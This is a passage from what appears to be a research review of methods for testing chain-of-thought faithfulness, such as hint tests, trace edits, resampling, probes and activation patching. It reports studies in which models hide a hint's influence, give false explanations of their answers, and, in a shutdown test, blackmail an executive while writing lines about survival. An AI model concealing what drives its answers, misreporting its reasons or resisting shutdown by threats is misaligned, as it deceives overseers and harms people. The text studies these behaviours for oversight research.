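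Zaman and Srivastava apply the same idea to hints. Let x be the original question and c the trace the model writes for it, and let x_h and c_h be the question with the hint and the trace written for that. If p_h is the probability of the hinted answer, the natural direct effect (NDE) and natural indirect effect (NIE) are

NDE = E[p_h(x_h, c) − p_h(x, c)]

NIE = E[p_h(x, c_h) − p_h(x, c)]

where E is the average over questions. The direct effect adds the hint but keeps the original trace. The indirect effect leaves the hint out and swaps in the trace the model wrote when it had the hint.

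In both calculations, the model processes the text of the trace afresh. The prompt used for the indirect effect no longer contains the hint, so this effect includes only the hint's influence through the words of the trace. The direct effect includes both ways the hint can bypass those words, by direct attention and through hidden states. This is close to the division an auditor needs, although each calculation pairs a prompt with a trace that the model might never have written for it.

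Suppose the hinted answer has these probabilities:

| | Original trace | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, and the indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, which is 0.15 more than their sum. This difference is an interaction, meaning that the hint and the new trace have more effect together than their separate effects add up to. For example, the trace might narrow the choice to two options, and the hint might then determine which one the model picks.

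The share of the effect attributed to the trace depends on whether the interaction between the hint and the trace is counted in the direct or the indirect effect. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) measures the direct effect with the mediator (here, the trace) already changed, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The direct effect is then 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40, and the trace accounts for the remaining 0.30 of the 0.70, or 43%. If the indirect effect is instead measured with the hint present, it is 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45, or 64% of the total. Both figures are valid, so a study should ideally report all four probabilities. Zaman and Srivastava report the direct and indirect effects but not the total, so their results don't show what share of the influence passed through the trace.

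The results do show that some of the hint's effect passed through the chain of thought. With the professor's opinion, this indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the analysis covered only traces that did not mention the hint. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and StrategyQA. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares.

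Zaman and Srivastava found that the metadata hint had negative indirect effects on Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, in both sets of questions they tried. The traces the model wrote with the hint made the hinted answer less likely than its original traces did. They suggest that such traces may suppress the hint's influence. If a model still switches to the hinted answer after writing such a trace, the hint must have acted at least partly by a route other than the trace's words.

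A positive indirect effect is compatible with post-hoc rationalisation, although Zaman and Srivastava sometimes imply otherwise. The sample traces in their paper end by stating the answer. A model given a trace that ends in "the correct answer is (D)" will probably choose D, whether or not the earlier steps contributed to that answer.

### Influence that a reader cannot see

Moving only part of a trace helps separate these possibilities. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 40 questions where a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the trace after each sentence in turn, placed each partial trace in a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100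 times.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence, so copying a stated answer from the last line can't explain all of it. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint.

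The experiment used only traces that ended in the hinted answer. A trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also make that answer more likely as more of the trace was included. The experiment therefore shows that the words in the traces supported the answer, but not how much of that support came from the hint. Measuring that would require comparing these traces with unhinted ones that ended in the same answer.

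Zaman and Srivastava's finding about indirect effects supports the claim that the trace carried the hint's influence, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that a reader could see that influence. In the apple problem with a teacher who thinks the answer is 8, the trace may or may not carry the hint's influence, and in either case a reader may or may not see signs of it in the text.

| | The trace mentions the teacher | The trace does not mention the teacher |
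|---|---|---|
| The influence passes through the words | The model writes "my teacher thinks it's 8, so 8" and copies its answer from that line | The model writes "23 − 20 = 2, and 2 + 6 = 8" because of the remark and copies its answer from that line |
| The influence bypasses the words | The model mentions the teacher in its trace but takes the 8 directly from the prompt | The model writes a trace that ends in 9 but takes the 8 directly from the prompt |

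Hint tests distinguish the columns and mediation analysis distinguishes the rows, although real cases can fall between the rows. The top-right case is the most worrying for an auditor looking for the remark's influence, because the trace matters to the answer but gives no sign of what shaped it. Zaman and Srivastava give an example of this case. A model correctly answered "closed" when asked what sort of electrical path a computer needs. When a metadata hint pointed to "open", it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and therefore open. A reader could spot the mistake but would have no reason to suspect a hint.

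When a question has no single right answer, a biased trace may not even contain a mistake. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess identical CVs under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Statements that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection, and the name affected which statements the model tended to make. Any one trace could look like a reasonable assessment, so a reader can detect the bias only by comparing many traces across names.

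There is little direct evidence on how closely the two properties are related. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) correlated whether a trace acknowledged an authority's opinion with that opinion's effect on the answer, measured by activation patching. The correlation was 0.006 across 30 traces, but only nine of them came from cases where the answer had changed. Among those nine it was 0.577, which is also too uncertain to establish a relationship.

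## Tests that change the trace

An experimenter can also keep the prompt fixed, edit the trace, and see whether the answer changes. The table shows six kinds of edit to the trace "23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9".

| Edit | Trace after the edit | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "3 + 6 = 9", or no trace at all | Whether the model can reach the same answer without the missing text |
| Truncation | "23 − 20 = 3" | Whether the model had already settled on its answer at that point |
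| Inserted error | "23 − 20 = 4", after which the model continues | Whether a false step carries through to the answer |
| Paraphrase | "Taking 20 from 23 leaves 3, and 6 more makes 9" | Whether the answer depends on the exact wording |
| Filler | A row of dots | Whether extra token positions are enough |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | A sentence about the weather | Whether the answer depends on what the text says or only on having ordinary text there |

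### The first set of tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter model by truncating its traces, inserting errors into them, paraphrasing them or replacing them with filler. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces were short, averaging four sentences.

In the truncation test, they cut each trace after every sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not affect that answer. The full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The gain in accuracy from writing a trace was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended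 on it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the traces more than they did on any other set except AQuA.

In the inserted-error test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. The score on AQuA was 0.52, compared with 0.44 for truncation, on a scale where 0 means the answer never changed. Errors also scored higher on the other seven datasets. An error can steer a model towards a wrong answer, whereas a truncated trace leaves it free to work out the right one. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, because the model samples a new continuation after the error and might have changed its answer even without the error.

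One of their examples shows why it helps to predict the new answer. The question says that 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the experimenters changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model picks the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. The error clearly affected the calculation, but the trace does not explain the final choice. If the question had been open-ended, the experimenters could have predicted an answer of 6% and checked for it.

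The paraphrase test looks for information hidden in the wording. Another model reworded the beginning of each trace without seeing the question, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every set, so these models probably did not rely on a private code in the reworded part. Lanham and colleagues did not reword whole traces because the last lines usually state the answer. The test could therefore miss a code that the model uses only in later steps.

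Replacing the trace with dots never improved accuracy over having no trace, although some newer models benefit from filler. On two sets, long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training.

In their ellipsis test, Zaman and Srivastava used a single ellipsis because they had previously found repeated filler less reliable. Irrelevant prose as long as the trace would be a useful comparison for both tests, since it provides the same number of token positions without the unusual repetition. However, it is still out of place in the middle of a calculation and may distract the model.

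### Larger models can do more without a trace

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by deleting the whole trace. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the answer was more likely to be the same with and without a trace when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

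They concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But a model that can answer without a trace, like the toy model that falls back on the prompt, may still use a trace when it has one.

The same issue affects *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which applied the same four tests in different languages and argues that faithfulness rises as a language's resource level falls. A model that is worse at answering directly in a language would need its written steps more, even if it used them the same way whenever they were present.

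### Planting a thought

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a new step to the trace instead of changing one that the model wrote. They call this method Thought Injection. They used 50 requests whose answers almost always include a particular item, such as Einstein for "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". They then began the trace with an instruction to leave that item out, and let the model continue.

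Extreme hints justified the instruction with hatred of humans, while plausible hints gave a milder reason, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. The researchers ran the model 15,000 times without a hint and 15,000 times with each kind. After the runs with a hint, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
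| Listed the item, no hint | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Listed the item, extreme hint | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Listed the item, plausible hint | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosed the extreme hint when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosed the plausible hint when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The effect on the lists is strong evidence that text in a trace can control an answer. The researchers predicted which item would disappear, and text that merely confused the models probably wouldn't remove that item so consistently. But a direct instruction is stronger than an ordinary reasoning step, so the result doesn't show how much the models rely on the traces they write themselves.

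Across the three models, the non-disclosure rate averaged 92% for extreme hints and 60% for plausible ones. The models usually gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to include a range of fields. A response counted as a disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own, so these rates may include partial admissions.

The rates for plausible hints are also hard to interpret because Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the question only when the model had left the item out, but in another that they asked it after all 30,000 runs with a hint. If they asked it every time, runs where the model had listed the item would count as non-disclosures, even though there was nothing to disclose. Leaving those runs out would raise DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate from 35% to as much as 63% for plausible hints, but only from 5% to 7% for extreme ones.

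The low disclosure rates concern a model's later explanations of its answer, not its trace. In these runs, the experimenters had put the reason for the omission in the trace. An auditor would have found it by reading the trace, but would usually have received a false explanation by asking the model.

### Errors at different points in the trace

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step's position affects how much the answer depends on it. The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three tasks: matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented creatures (PrOntoQA), and math word problems (GSM8K). They put an error into one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", removed all the later steps and had the model answer.

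Let M be the gap between the model's score for the correct answer and its highest score for any other. The effect of the error is then

(M with the original trace − M with the edited trace) / |M with the original trace| × 100

A value of 100 means the edit removed the model's entire preference for the correct answer, and a negative value means the edit strengthened that preference.

On GSM8K, the average score was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61 for Gemma-2-9B. On the logic puzzles, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, even though Gemma got 99% of the puzzles right. A model that ignored its trace would score about 0, so Gemma's confidence did depend on the trace. Gemma was less confident with the complete, correct trace than with the shortened version that contained an error. Ye and colleagues nonetheless interpret its score as a sign of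 post-hoc rationalisation.

Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through a trace and then declines. But in their detailed results, only three of the nine combinations of model and task peak within that range, given the trace lengths they state. For two of the models, the effect on the logic puzzles peaks at the last step, so there is no later decline.

Removing the steps after an error also makes the pattern hard to interpret, because the amount removed ranges from almost the whole trace for an error near the beginning to very little for one near the end. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a small effect may mean that the model did not rely on a step, or that the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

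### When the answer stays the same

A model may give the same answer after an edit because it corrected the error the edit introduced. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the claim in the first step of traces from an agent based on GPT-4o, then let the agent continue. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the edited step denied that humans cause climate change, yet the agent reached almost the same answer as before.

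Khanzadeh concludes that such traces are "Reasoning Theater" and that the model's existing knowledge determines the answer. But Khanzadeh reports that the agent often corrected the contradiction in a later step and returned to its usual answer, so in those runs the answer may have depended entirely on the corrected part of the trace. The evidence is also limited, because the paper describes 500 questions but bases its overall rate of 77% on 30 traces.

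Reading the continuation can help distinguish between the possible explanations. Suppose an experimenter changes the apple trace to "23 − 20 = 4" and the model still answers 9:

- If the model writes "wait, that should be 3", it read the error and repaired it.
- If it writes "3 + 6 = 9" without comment, it probably recomputed the 3 from the prompt.
- If it writes "4 + 6 = 10" and then answers 9, the answer does not follow from the text and must have come from somewhere else.

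Only the last case is clear evidence that the model bypassed the trace in the edited run. Even then, the model might have used its original trace and bypassed the edited one only because it seemed wrong. Forcing the model to answer immediately would prevent it from writing a correction, but not from recomputing the answer internally.

### When the edit itself disrupts the model

An answer may also change because the edited text is strange, rather than because the model needed the original. Ye and colleagues tried to avoid this by keeping each edited step within two tokens of its original length. They also rejected edits that raised the text's perplexity by more than a factor of 1.5 for GSM8K or 3.5 for the other tasks. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the model. These filters exclude garbled text, but they may still admit fluent false statements that the model would not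 have written at that point.

A better safeguard is to compare two equally unusual edits, only one of which should affect the answer. In the apple problem, one edit could change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 4", and the other could add an equally false sum about something else. If both edits reduce accuracy by the same amount, the model is probably reacting to the presence of an error. If the first edit changes the answer to 10 and the second leaves it at 9, the model is more likely to be using the intermediate result.

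Wei and colleagues at IBM deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt or trace, kept the wording of the later sentences fixed, and measured how much less probable each one became. They used these drops in probability to estimate how much each sentence supports the ones after it. Across four models and five datasets, dependence on the prompt was high at the start of the trace, fell, and then generally rose again in the second half. Wei and colleagues suggest that it rose because the models were checking their results against the question.

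Redundancy affects this method too. Deleting "23 − 20 = 3" from the apple trace leaves the 3 in "3 + 6 = 9", so the probability of the final 9 may hardly change. The deleted step can look unimportant even though the model needed it to write the next one.

Wei and colleagues tested their rankings by deleting the top-ranked sentences together and measuring the drop in probability. On GSM8K, their method scored 3–19% higher than the best version of a method that blocks attention to each sentence. This comparison favours their method because both the method and the test delete text.

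### Resampling

Resampling replaces a sentence with alternatives that the model writes itself. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the researchers cut a trace just before a sentence and had the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They did the same from just after the sentence, and compared the two distributions of answers. To keep only real alternatives, they discarded runs in which the new sentence meant much the same as the original. The importance of sentence S is then

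D_KL(p(answer | a different sentence in place of S) ‖ p(answer | S))

Resampling a sentence works like a randomised experiment. The prompt and the earlier text are the same in every run, so only chance determines which sentence the model writes next. If different sentences lead to different answers more often than chance would explain, the choice of sentence affected the answer. The alternatives are also natural, because the model wrote them in that context.

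Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, for a total of 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a large rise in accuracy at this sentence.

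Truncation did not show that sentence 13 mattered, because the model had only announced the conversion and not yet done it. The same contrast appeared across the 20 traces. When Bogdan and colleagues forced an immediate answer after each sentence, which tests what the model can already answer, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, which tests where its reasoning is heading, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more effect than calculations.

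### Why resampling and hand edits can disagree

Resampling finds the points where the reasoning could have gone differently, so it can give a low score to a step the model needs. In the apple problem, a model will almost always write "23 − 20 = 3", and will write it again if an experimenter removes it. The step's measured importance will be close to zero, even though changing the 3 to a 4 by hand might change the answer.

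In the CV experiment described earlier, Macar and colleagues found that the concluding sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. Resampling it had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already made a rejection nearly certain. Changing "no" to "yes" by hand might still have reversed the decision, because the model could copy its answer from that sentence.

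The opposite disagreement also occurs. Macar and colleagues compared hand edits with resampling in a test where a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. In some runs, the model threatens to reveal the affair. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to reconsider. Some were handwritten or came from other traces, and the model produced others when the researchers resampled from the point of insertion.

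The handwritten and borrowed sentences had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail, while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced the rate by up to 100%. The effects on the text immediately after the edit were more similar, with handwritten sentences changing the model's plan in 65% of cases and resampled ones in 67%. This suggests that the model often returned to its original plan after a handwritten sentence. The resampled sentences may also have been more specific to the situation, so their natural fit may not be the only reason for their larger effect on blackmail.

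The result was different for mathematics problems, where handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. Hand edits are therefore not always weaker, and an auditor would need to check whether they are for each kind of task.

After resampling removes an idea, a model can also express it again later in the trace, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed out and counted the attempts. In four reasoning models, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four attempts. Removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003. Statements of a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

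The larger effect for plans is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers measured it using only the runs in which the removed idea never came back. This selects runs by what happened later, so the comparison loses the benefits of randomisation. Runs in which the model never plans blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had.

### Judging importance from the text

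If the important steps were obvious from the text, an auditor could find them without resampling. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this by comparing language models' judgements of importance with measured effects. They defined a step's effect as

P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing before it)

They estimated each probability from 50 runs. The standard error of the difference between two such estimates can be as high as 0.1, the smallest effect they wanted to detect. They therefore pooled neighbouring steps and looked for points where the probability changed and stayed changed.

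Such steps made up only about 2% of those Qwen3-1.7B wrote in its non-thinking mode, and they were hard to recognise. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this had no effect on the probability of reaching its final answer. The second time, it found a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

Models that rated the steps from the text alone did better than chance but far worse than the noise in the measurements allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models for the task. Among the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55–60% were important when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Given the noise, the best possible rates were about 62% for wrong answers and 72% for right ones. Important steps may be easier to identify when the answer is wrong because the decisive step is often a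 final answer that doesn't follow from the reasoning before it.

Du and colleagues also repeated a hint test on 100 moral dilemmas. At least one step mattered in 58% of the traces written without a hint and 15% of those written with one. With a hint, the model gave the suggested verdict 95% of the time. The hint had usually made the verdict close to certain before the model wrote its first step. The model may still have copied the verdict from its trace, but almost any trace it was likely to write would have led to the same verdict.

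### What a changed answer leaves open

When an edit to the trace changes the answer in the predicted way and a comparable irrelevant edit does not, the answer depends on the text. This doesn't show that the model's computation matches the steps the text describes. In Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test, for example, unchanged accuracy after rewording is evidence against the wording carrying hidden information, but it doesn't show that the model carried out the steps as written.

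The result also doesn't show why the model wrote the text. Changing the last line of the apple trace to 10 could make a model answer 10 whether it had done the sum or rationalised the teacher's 9.

A stated motive is even harder to test. Macar and colleagues' results suggest that the sentences about survival did not cause the blackmail, but, as the researchers point out, they do not rule out that a survival goal influenced the decision through the models' hidden states. Editing the text cannot settle this, because a model could have such a goal whether or not it writes about it.

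## Reading and changing a model's internal states

Researchers study influences that never appear in the text by working directly with the model's hidden states, which usually requires access to its weights. They can read information from the states, which is a diagnostic, or change the states and see whether the answer changes, which can be a causal test if the change is well designed.

### Probes and lenses

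To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many runs and label each one, for example with the answer the model later gave. They then train a small classifier to predict the label from the state. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The weights w and the constant b come from training. If the probe predicts well on new runs, the states contain the information. Each probe detects only what its labels describe, so researchers must know in advance what they are looking for.

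A lens needs no labels, because it translates a hidden state into words from the model's own vocabulary. At the top layer, a model multiplies its hidden state by a matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is readable in late layers but often not in early ones, because different layers represent information differently.

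The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for these differences. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to a hidden state would change the top-layer states at that position and all later ones. They averaged these derivatives over many positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, which translates from that layer to the top one:

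softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The gradient of the answer loss applies to one answer in one context. Averaging over many contexts shows which words a hidden state generally makes the model more likely to write, either next or later.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and read its states at the final position, just before the answer. The lens's top result was 21 in the middle layers, then 42, and finally the answer, 49. The model had done three steps of arithmetic, one more than the apple sum requires, in a single pass without writing any of them down.

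The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. It also lists words without showing how they relate to each other. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the lens identifies the variables a model is working with, but not how the model computes them. In the apple problem, it might show a 9 without showing whether the 9 came from the sum or from the teacher's remark.

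In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) applied the Jacobian lens at the ends of sentences and clauses throughout each trace. They compared traces that a benchmark labelled faithful with traces labelled unfaithful for the same questions. In a Qwen3 model, the states typical of faithful traces stayed close to words about the task, and words about checking became more common later. The states typical of unfaithful traces moved away from the task early and towards words for explaining and reporting. These are average differences between the two groups, and they don't show what produced any particular answer.

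### Answers that appear before the trace ends

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B settle on an answer to multiple-choice questions. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

They tried three ways of predicting the model's final answer from each successive part of the trace. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and report whether the trace had indicated an answer yet.

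On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the text revealed the answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one of these traces, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

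Boppana and colleagues summarise this with the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises and how fast the text reader's does. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. Because the measure compares slopes, it would be zero even if the probe's accuracy stayed a constant amount above the text reader's, so a value near zero doesn't mean that the trace shows all the information in the hidden states at that point.

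Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe's confidence was lower. However, they did not reliably occur when the probe's prediction changed.

Linear probes, which read one position at a time, performed near chance. The successful probes used attention to combine the states from all positions so far. A probe may therefore fail because it is the wrong type, so its failure doesn't show that the information is missing.

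Other studies have also found early answers. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Cox and colleagues could usually decode the final answer from the last position before the trace began. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) used behavioural tests to place the point of commitment 25% to 48% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and whether it was in thinking mode. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) first located this point by truncating traces, then trained probes that could find it from hidden states in several model families.

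Models do not always reach their answers early. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen2.5 models after each step of grade-school word problems. On problems they eventually got right, the models had the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. Boppana and colleagues found that probes could decode answers earlier in the largest DeepSeek-R1 model than in its smaller distilled versions. Whether an answer appears early seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

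*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls the steps after commitment "epiphenomenal", meaning they have no effect on the answer. An early answer does not establish this, because the model may still copy its final answer from the last line of the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a completed trace tended to take their answer from where the trace explicitly stated it, even though they had needed the earlier steps to work it out.

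### Information that can be decoded but is not used

A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the answer. After a model reads the teacher's remark, its hidden states will probably represent the teacher's 9 whether or not the model relies on it. A probe would detect the 9 in both cases.

Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They asked a model to do four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, and say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks.

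They then exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. Each word has a direction in the space of hidden states, and they swapped how far the state pointed in the two directions while leaving the rest unchanged. The model now identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. It must have used information about the language for those two tasks, but not the representation the lens had found.

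A lens can also miss information that a model seems to use. When a model continued text with fixed-width lines, the lens showed no count of the characters, yet the model broke its lines in about the right place. The count appeared in the lens when the researchers asked the model for it. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious with a lens therefore cannot conclude that nothing suspicious is there.

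Swaps are more informative when researchers predict the new answer in advance. Researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

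The direction for "spider" might already partly encode the answer, 8. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, and applied both kinds of swap at different depths. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

Other interventions on early answers are harder to interpret. *Committed Before Reasoning* reports that Cox and colleagues flipped the final answer in over half of cases by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the hidden states. This shows that the direction can control the answer, but the added change may be stronger than anything in a normal run.

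*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction of the answer token from the hidden states at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on a set of logic problems, with the largest effect in the late layers. But the model uses that direction to score the answer at the output, so removing it in a late layer would lower the answer's score whether the answer came from the trace, the prompt or an early guess.

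### Patching the trace's positions

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run with those from another. If the two runs differ in a known way, the effect on the answer shows whether the replaced states carried that difference. In February 2026, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used patching to define the CoT Mediation Index (CMI), which compares the effect of patching a trace with the effect of patching other text.

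They start with two prompts, one with a trace and one without. At one layer, they take hidden states from the run without a trace and put them at the trace positions in the other run. They then measure D_trace, the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer. For comparison, they patch an equal number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace. They repeat this with several random choices and take the average drop, D_control. The index is

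CMI = max(0, D_trace − D_control) / (D_trace + D_control)

If patching raises the answer's probability, they count the drop as zero. They also set the index to zero when the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, and never let the denominator fall below 0.001.

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching the control positions lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Drops of 0.006 and 0.002 would also give 0.5, although patching would then hardly affect the answer. The index measures how specific an effect is to the trace, so readers also need the two drops to see how large the effect is.

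Sathyanarayanan and colleagues calculated the index for 11 models and averaged it over all layers. These are seven of their results.

| Model | Mean CMI | Share of layers with an index above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 12.66% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 2.66% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.14% |
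| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0.00% |

They conclude that training a model for reasoning increases its reliance on the trace more than making it larger does. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored much higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times its size. But this comparison involves only two models and the first 20 prompts in a file of StrategyQA questions. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are also identical, including the number of layers and which were active. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to produce identical rows, so at least one row is probably a mistake.

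A zero at one layer means only that the trace positions no longer have a specific effect from that layer onwards. The model may still have used the trace, because attention may already have moved the information elsewhere, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn. For example, if attention copies the 9 from the trace to the answer position at layer 10, patching the trace positions at layer 20 will have no effect.

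The control can also make the index zero, even when patching the trace has a large effect. The control positions are outside the trace and include the question, which a model normally needs, so patching the question can do as much damage as patching the trace.

The largest problem is that the models did not write the traces. For StrategyQA, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues took the traces from the dataset, which supplies relevant facts and a breakdown of each question. The results therefore concern how models process supplied text. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the prompt contained only the line "Let's think step by step" before the answer. The index was close to zero in almost every case, and the paper describes this as near-total bypass, even though the prompt contained no reasoning to bypass.

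On 20 grade-school word problems with written solutions, the index for one small model, DialoGPT-large, ranged from 0 to 0.868 and was 0 on five of them. This variation is a good reason not to apply a model's average to an individual answer.

### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, changed smaller parts of a hidden state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of learned directions called features. Its encoder and decoder are

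a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

where ĥ is the reconstructed state, and the function σ, together with training, leaves most of the numbers in a at zero. Each remaining number gives the strength of one feature, which often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

Wang and colleagues compared two passes through the model, one in which it answers the question directly and one in which it answers after a trace it wrote earlier. They recorded the hidden state at the answer position in both passes and measured how much the features of the two states overlapped.

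| Overlap score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| CC-SAE | Cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths |
| Jaccard similarity | Number of features active in both passes, divided by the number active in either |
| Recall | Total strength, after the trace, of the features active in the direct pass, divided by their total strength in the direct pass |

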